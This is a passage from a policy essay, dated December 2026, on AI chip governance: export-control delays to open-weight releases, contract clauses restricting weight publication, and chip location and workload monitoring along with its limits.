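If chip controls can't prevent a release, they may still postpone it. One indication of how long is the lag between closed and open models in writing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview could do this in April 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the lag on this benchmark was a little over four months. However, Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in alarming results about open ones, and Epoch AI's broader cyber index implies a longer lag.

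Some defenders used those months well. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

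Few organisations can move that fast. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and in the software of network devices, which owners often update late or never. *A year to fix security*, a blog post by jyn, argues that AI has made finding flaws quick and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer ships a fix one month after the closed model appears, and the number of devices without the fix then halves every three months. If open weights with the same skill arrive in month 4, half the devices are still vulnerable. If they arrive in month 12, about 8 per cent are. The extra eight months would protect hospitals and small companies far more than Mozilla, which had done much of its work within weeks.

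Even Mozilla could use the extra time. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of about $1,000 per Firefox release. To solve this, Mozilla would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which finding more bugs would not do. Changing a release process can take many months.

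Stretching a follower's lag from 4 months to 12 would take a large cut in its training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the extra eight months would take a cut to about a fifth of what the follower would otherwise have (10^(8/12) ≈ 4.6). If it falls threefold a year, a cut to about half would be enough. This assumes that compute is what holds the follower back, which isn't always true. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 of Grok 4's training compute and slightly outscored it less than seven months later.

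### Whether a few months justify the cost

The main objection to relying on delay is that it does a lot of harm to gain a few months. American companies lose sales, Huawei gains customers, and defenders lose cheap tools. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a security team checking its own network would save just as much. Hugging Face, which hosts most published weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then protect against millions more.

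Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, much faster than a hospital can. On this view, releasing a model to everyone at once favours attackers, and giving it to defenders first makes up for some of their slowness. The benefit also lasts, because flaws that defenders fix early stay fixed after the weights are released.

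This reply depends on defenders having the closed model during the delay. Mozilla did, but a small software project without access to Mythos Preview gained nothing from the wait. The reply is also stronger for software than for biology, where there is no equivalent of a software update and a new vaccine may take longer than the delay. A four-month delay therefore seems worth having as a by-product of controls that governments already want for military reasons. It would be hard to justify the controls for that delay alone, unless the closed developers gave many more defenders early access.

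## Making the release of weights a condition of chip licences and cloud contracts

Mistral can buy as many chips as it can afford and still publishes its largest model, so a limit on chips can't by itself keep dangerous weights offline. But a developer that needs chips won't want to lose access to them, so a government or a cloud company could supply them on condition that the developer does not publish a dangerous model.

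### What a release condition is

A release condition is a term in a chip licence or cloud contract that restricts publication of the weights of certain models. The restriction usually lasts until the developer meets a specific requirement, such as passing a safety test. In the meantime the developer can still train the model, use it and sell access to it.

A ban on a customer is based on who the customer is, so a Chinese company that can't buy Blackwell chips wouldn't get them by promising to keep its models private. Making that promise a condition of buying chips gives the company a reason to make it, but only while it wants more chips from the same suppliers.

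| Form | Who is bound | Who enforces it | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in an export licence | The buyer of the chips | BIS | Buyers that need no licence |
| Rule triggered by an end use | Anyone who supplies or operates the chips | BIS | Users of chips outside US rules |
| Clause in a cloud contract | The customer renting the chips | The provider | Developers with their own chips |

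Under a licence condition, BIS might let a Malaysian company import 5,000 B200s provided that nobody uses them to train a model and then publishes it untested. An end-use rule would instead require a licence whenever a supplier knows that a data centre's customer plans to do this. This rule could apply to chips that are already installed, like the November 2026 rule on rentals. A cloud provider can write such a clause into its contracts without government action.

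### The 2025 control on model weights

As of early December 2026, no US rule in force expressly makes chip access depend on keeping weights unpublished. The closest rule is the condition on H200 sales to China that limits transfers of trained weights, which may or may not cover publication. In Europe, the Commission can order a developer to restrict a dangerous model, but the developer's supply of chips does not depend on complying.

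The US government came closer to controlling weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden administration rule on worldwide chip exports that was later abandoned. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled goods and technology (as ECCN 4E091). A developer would have needed a licence to send them to a company based outside the United States and 18 close allies, and the bureau would normally have refused.

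BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad. It treated a foreign data centre as a plant, the controlled chips inside as major components, and the weights as the plant's product.

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also thought that open weights helped small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

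Under the exemption, a developer could post a covered model's weights online for everyone, including a company in Brazil, without a licence. To send the same weights only to that company, the developer needed a licence that it would probably not get.

Any developer who published a model could also have loosened the control on other developers' closed models. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best published model. If someone published a model with abilities that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach, every closed model trained with less than that would have become free to export, because BIS saw no reason for anyone to steal a model weaker than one they could download for free.

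### Conditions on approved data centres

The January 2025 rule also let approved data centre operators import many more chips if they accepted certain conditions. They needed permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a company based outside the allied countries. They had to keep covered weights on dedicated machines, vet their staff, pass a yearly outside audit and report their chips twice a year. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval.

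Operators also had to tightly restrict any connection fast enough to copy the weights out within six months. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it in six months requires about 127 kilobytes per second, so the condition would have applied even to very slow connections.

Yet the conditions end with an exemption stating that none of them "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The model's owner could therefore publish in full the same weights that an operator had to protect from a slow leak.

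National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, the claim over weights trained abroad, and the special approval for data centres. The approval's conditions are still a useful model for requiring the release of weights, because they tied the supply of chips to how an operator behaved for years afterwards.

### Other precedents

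BIS issued a policy statement in May 2025 that resembles an end-use rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated training AI models for companies based in China as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that did such training could end up on the US Entity List if the model could support those uses. This applied whether or not anyone planned to publish the model.

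The US chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates come with security and reporting requirements. Public descriptions of them focus on keeping the chips away from China and do not mention a promise to keep weights private, although the governments may have agreed unpublished terms. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE unless everyone involved is on a preapproved list. BIS could make releasing weights a condition of those licences or of preapproval.

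The large American cloud companies' standard terms prohibit illegal and harmful uses and let the provider suspend a customer. Under these terms, a customer generally owns any model it trains and can publish it or keep it private. A provider might argue that publishing a dangerous model was a harmful use of its service, but after publication it could only refuse the customer further service.

The January 2025 rule would have had American providers ask any foreign-owned customer training a model covered by ECCN 4E091 whether it intended to export the model. A release condition would need a similar question about publication.

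### A sample clause

A release condition in a cloud contract might read as follows.

1. Scope. This clause covers every model that the customer trains wholly or partly on the provider's chips. It also binds the customer's affiliates and anyone the customer allows to use the chips. The customer must put the same terms in its contracts with them and let the provider enforce those terms directly.
2. Compute trigger. The clause applies to a model expected to reach 10²⁵ FLOP of total training compute, including post-training and any work on other companies' chips. If the customer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them counts too, unless they were already public and the customer adds less than a quarter of the original compute.
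3. Evaluation before release. The customer may not publish the weights, or copy them out of the data centres named in this contract, until an independent evaluator has tested the model. The evaluator must also test it after trying to remove its safeguards. If the model would give people substantially more help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack than published models already do, the customer must keep the weights private.
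4. Notice. The customer must notify the provider and the evaluator at least 30 days before a model reaches the trigger. It must then submit the finished model 60 days before publication. If the evaluator has not reported after 60 days, the customer may publish.
5. Remedy. If the customer breaks this clause, the provider will stop its service immediately and inform the other participating providers, which will not supply the customer for three years. The limits on publication continue after the contract ends.

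The trigger matches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. ECCN 4E091's threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude both Llama 3.1 405B and, on the estimate used earlier, Kimi K3. Even 10²⁵ might not cover V4-Pro, which DeepSeek pretrained with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The clause would apply to that model only if post-training raised the total above the threshold.

### Five cases

Suppose a French developer rents 3,000 B200s in Norway for 60 days and trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Kimi K3. At a steady rate, the training run will reach the trigger on day 50, so the developer has to give notice by day 20. It submits the finished model on day 60 and can publish the weights on day 120 if the evaluator finds no serious new danger. Two months is a significant delay when the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. If the model fails the test, the developer can still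 sell access to it.

The developer also has to trust the evaluator with the weights, which are extremely valuable. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) raises this problem for government checks on how companies use chips, asking who would do the checking and how the checkers would keep companies' information secure. Under the sample clause, the evaluator could work inside the Norwegian data centre, so that the weights never leave it.

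A less honest developer might copy the weights to an affiliate abroad and have the affiliate publish them. A 100-gigabit line can carry a two-terabyte file in under three minutes. Because the copying breaks the clause, the provider would not have to prove who posted the file. But it would still have to notice the transfer, and stopping the service would not recover the copy. A strict limit on outgoing data, like the one in the 2025 conditions, could make the transfer take months. Developers would resist such a limit because they often need to move models between sites.

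A customer can also stay below the trigger. If the French developer stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it can publish immediately, however dangerous the model is. As training takes less compute, a fixed trigger might cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models with the same ability. The developer could also split training between two providers, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each. The clause applies to the total, but neither provider can see it, so both depend on what the developer tells them.

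If a start-up downloads Kimi K3 and fine-tunes it with 1 per cent of the original compute, the clause does not apply, because the weights were already public and the start-up added so little compute. If the start-up had licensed another company's unpublished model instead, the original compute would count and the model would need testing. ECCN 4E091 contained a similar but much more generous exemption to protect useful fine-tuning. It allowed at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, which is more than Kimi K3's entire training run. Under either exemption, someone could add a dangerous skill by training on specialised biological data.

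The last case is a reseller that rents the 3,000 B200s and sublets them to a developer the provider has never dealt with. If the provider could act only against the reseller, it would have to cut off all the reseller's customers to stop one of them. The sample clause avoids this by giving the provider rights against the developer too, but only if the reseller includes the required terms. The January 2025 rule also relied on promises about subletting, requiring buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not rent out chips to train covered models for companies based elsewhere. Suppliers had to send BIS the certificate only when a buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, which would have left many smaller resellers unrecorded.

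### Whether BIS has the power

The authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is clearest when a buyer already needs a licence. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS require licences and take other action needed to carry out the law, and BIS already attaches conditions about security and remote customers to H200 licences. A condition restricting the publication of weights would need a similar link to national security. BIS provided much of the case for that link in 2025, when it warned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to its abilities. Publishing the weights would give the group the same access.

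The larger difficulty is that many developers need no licence. The January 2025 rule would have let BIS attach conditions to chip exports almost everywhere. BIS now has no licence to attach conditions to when Mistral buys chips for a data centre in France or Meta buys them in the United States.

An end-use rule could cover more developers, but it would depend on BIS's disputed power to regulate what happens in a data centre after the chips arrive. A rule about publication would extend that power further than the rule on rentals does, because a developer can publish weights long after it has stopped using the chips.

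### Published information and free speech

US export rules generally do not apply to "published" information or software, meaning material made freely available to the public, including online. This exclusion lets scientists publish their work without asking for a licence. ECCN 4E091 used the same definition to exempt open weights.

A release condition might avoid the exclusion by regulating the chips. A developer that broke its promise would lose access to chips, while the published weights would remain outside the rules. No court appears to have tested this argument, and a developer could reply that BIS was doing indirectly what its regulations prevent it from doing directly. BIS could also change the exclusion. It did so in 2020 for certain files that let a machine produce a gun, and those files stay under export control even after someone posts them online.

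An American developer could also object under the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the export licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling.

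Courts might give model weights less protection than source code, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend a release condition on the same ground. The 60-day limit in the sample clause would help, since courts are especially suspicious of officials who can delay speech indefinitely.

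The strength of the objection also depends on whom the condition binds. In 2020, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Malaysian data centre operator would therefore have a weak claim, although Americans who wanted the model might argue that they have a right to receive it. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private cloud company can choose to adopt the clause. If officials pressured it, customers could argue that the government had in effect imposed the restriction.

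### Competition between providers

A cloud company that adopts the clause alone will lose customers to competitors that don't. If nine of ten large providers insist on testing, a developer that wants to avoid it can rent from the tenth. Cloud companies therefore face the same collective-action problem as developers.

Governments could require every provider to include a weight-release clause, but this would take international agreement. Bernabei and colleagues expect countries building new AI industries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, to be reluctant to join a US-led regime. They also cite a French government commission that saw President Biden's AI order as reinforcing American dominance. Agreement could also take too long. They count about 11 years between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material and the start of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

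The United States could act faster alone, because its export rules apply to nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China. It could block chip sales to operators that leave the clause out of their contracts, though it would need new rules for those that can now buy without a licence. Strict terms would give some customers a reason to move to Huawei's chips. The shared three-year exclusion may break competition law unless a government authorises it, because competing companies would be agreeing not to serve a customer.

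### Weights that are already online

Once weights are published, no remedy can remove them from the internet, so the clause has to deter publication or physically prevent it. A refund or fine tied to the rental price would probably be too small to deter a large developer. Renting 3,000 B200s for 60 days, or 4.3 million GPU-hours, would cost about $22 million even at $5 per GPU-hour, which is well above the prices used earlier.

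Losing future chips is a much heavier penalty. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer whose supply does not grow for three years will have less than 1 per cent of what it needs to keep up. But the threat of losing them does not work on a developer that can switch to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or on one that is about to go out of business. A government that wants the model published could also promise to replace the lost supply.

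### Which form survives best

These objections apply least to the cloud clause. A private contract does not depend on BIS's authority or the published-information exclusion, and it raises no obvious First Amendment claim when the provider adopts it freely. The provider can also cut off a customer the same day, whereas BIS can't easily recover chips that a buyer already owns.

Competition is the clause's main weakness, and BIS could reduce it by granting chip licences only to data centre operators that include the clause in their cloud contracts. That would cover operators without an American parent in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and some in the UAE. Congress could extend the requirement to American providers, but their American customers could then challenge it on free-speech grounds.

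A condition in a cloud contract can't bind a developer that trains on its own chips, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. So at most, a government could make developers withhold dangerous weights if they rent their computing power and expect to need more from the same suppliers.

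## Checking where chips are and what they train

A licence condition or a cloud contract works only if someone can tell when a buyer breaks it. That requires separate checks of where a chip is and what it is computing. A chip can be in the Malaysian data centre named on its licence and still be training a model for a company in Beijing, while a chip smuggled to Shanghai may be used only to recommend videos.

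### Measuring distance with a ping

A ping is a short message that asks for a reply. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer called a landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The random number stops the operator from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature identifies the chip. The server then measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

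maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away, in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be in mainland China. A chip in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

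Light could make the trip from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and back in about 2 milliseconds. The other 3 milliseconds are delay, because signals move through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables don't run straight, and the routers and the chip take time to process the message. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. If a busy network stretched the reply to 15 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,250 kilometres, and the test could no longer rule out Hainan. To reduce the effect of such delays, the server can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply.

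Delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler therefore can't pass the test by slowing the signal, though an honest operator with a bad connection may fail it. To pass, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it on a computer in Malaysia. If every chip has its own key, hiding 2,000 chips means doing this 2,000 times, unless a software flaw exposes all the keys at once.

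The test is weaker near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in China. More servers in different directions would narrow the area where the chip could be. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Two eight-chip B300 servers ordinarily cost more than that.

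### Inspections and signed statements

A smuggler can also keep a chip offline. The chip's failure to reply is a warning, but it doesn't show where the chip went. An inspector who visits the data centre can count the chips, including disconnected ones, and read their serial numbers. However, inspections take a lot of labour and show only what was there that day. An operator that knows the date can borrow chips to fill the gaps or move illicit ones out.

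Inspectors also need access. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He conceded that computers containing Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, which Nvidia had previously played down, but said he had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He blamed a supply chain in which chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer".

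The cheapest check is attestation, a signed statement by a company that its chips are where they should be. It works for offline chips too, but a company willing to smuggle chips would probably also sign a false statement. Attestation's main value may be that prosecutors can charge the company for making that false statement.

None of these methods would detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad, because the chips never leave the approved site. Location checks therefore address only diversion, which is probably a smaller channel than renting.

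### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them.

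The department could choose the mechanism. The options include inspections, company attestations and pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department could therefore comply with the act without requiring any new technology. A separate rule, also due within a year, would require reports to BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place or when there is evidence of tampering.

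Rehman, who has no legal background, makes two criticisms that the quoted text supports. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Its deadlines are also longer than those in the May 2025 version, which gave the department 180 days for the first mechanisms. Under the later text, the department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If Congress passed the act in December 2026, the basic checks might not start until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not start until December 2030.

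As of 4 December 2026, Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it could become law as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text was due that month. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

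### Whether the tracking works

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips for physics experiments, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the technical requirements: "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

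Foster cosponsors the bill and is recalling a conversation, so his account alone wouldn't settle the matter. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

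Nvidia's own product is better evidence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software helps customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

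It therefore seems feasible to estimate where a cooperative customer's chips are. The industry's objection that the technology is untested is stronger, since nobody appears to have shown that it works at scale against customers trying to defeat it. The bill allows for this by requiring only "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time it becomes law.

Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It can't switch chips off. A customer could presumably uninstall it, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for failing to comply. Companies that want to keep buying chips might comply anyway to avoid losing access to future ones. A sales executive at a server supplier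 with customers in Malaysia said the supplier would adopt the tool if doing so helped win approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

The requirement may also miss the companies that are most important to catch. A front company that buys and resells servers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, doesn't rent out computing power, so it might not count as a neocloud.

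### What a provider can see without reading the data

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening the customer's files. Billing and maintenance records show the number and type of chips the customer uses, how long they run, how they are connected, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them.

Training and inference usually look different in these records. Chips training a model work in step for weeks, whereas chips running a finished model answer separate requests, and their load rises and falls with the number of users. Ansari reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

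When large training runs are rare, most of the jobs the software flags can be false alarms. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of jobs of each kind. It would flag 9 or 10 of the training runs, but also about 50 other jobs. A provider could investigate the customers behind these 60 or so jobs, but a government shouldn't cut them off on this evidence.

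The 95 per cent figure also comes from customers who weren't hiding anything. Ansari finds no systematic test against customers who disguise their work, and cites one calculation that a developer could split the training of BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The developers of another model, INTELLECT-1, trained it on scattered machines that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which removes much of the regular traffic a provider would look for. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise as training even when customers hide nothing, because a model generating attempts at a problem looks much like a model serving users.

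Stronger evidence would have to come from the chip or the developer. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner with control of the chip's firmware might alter them. Under a proposal called proof of training, a developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector would repeat the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and check that the results match the saved weights. Repeating 1 per cent of the training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 308,000 GPU-hours, and the inspector would need access to the weights and data.

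### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for governing chips by how close they are to use. Those rated "deployable now" have working systems or prototypes, and those rated "near term" need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that require research are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to being built. Some mechanisms appear twice because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

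| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records; recognising training by cooperative customers; power monitoring; trade data | On-site inspection | Suspending cloud customers; export controls; reporting thresholds |
| Near term | Recognising disguised training; customer checks; location software; chip registry | Remote checks using existing security hardware | External limits on cluster networks; wider supply-chain controls |
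| Requires research | Counting operations on the chip | Secure hardware that certifies a workload; proof of training; a sealed processor that records a chip's work; remote checks that resist a hostile government | Built-in off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | – | Joint control of training runs by several parties | On-chip networking limits; political acceptance of remote disablement |

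The ratings come from published literature rather than new tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings suggest that governments can already monitor operators who cooperate but are years from verifying the work of those who don't. Ansari cites an estimate that counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

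Even on the shorter estimate, that would be mid-2032. If the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. A few hundred of today's B200s could train it in 90 days.

### Security and privacy objections

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong objection to an off-switch, since an attacker who controlled one could shut down hospitals or banks, but a much weaker objection to a ping, which only requires the chip to sign a number. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft Chip Security Act prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and leaves more invasive measures for later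 study.

Any software that sends data out of a secure building still adds some risk. Military and other sensitive sites may keep their chips off the internet, and the bill would let them continue to do so by allowing on-site audits instead. Foster plans another bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. That proposal is harder to defend on security grounds because, although it could stop smuggled chips from working, it would also give whoever controls the licences something close to an off-switch.

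Monitoring workloads raises more privacy concerns than tracking location. Knowing that a chip is in Malaysia reveals little about its user, but a competitor could learn from records of chip-hours and network traffic when a developer is training its next model and roughly how large it is. Providers already hold these records, so a government could limit the harm by asking only for totals above a high threshold. That wouldn't reassure a country that distrusts the United States. Foreign governments may agree to inspections, as they do for nuclear material, and still refuse to buy chips that the US government can track or disable.

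### Why monitoring can't predict release

Even perfect monitoring would not show whether a developer will publish its weights. Suppose two companies each rent 3,000 B200s in the same building for 60 days and train similar models. One plans to sell access to its model, and the other plans to post its weights online. Their locations, power use, network traffic and total FLOP could be identical until the second company uploads the weights.

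A provider might notice two terabytes of data leaving a data centre, but the first company would create the same traffic by copying its model to another data centre to serve customers there. Monitoring can show that a training run is large enough to trigger a release condition, but the developer still decides whether to keep its promise.
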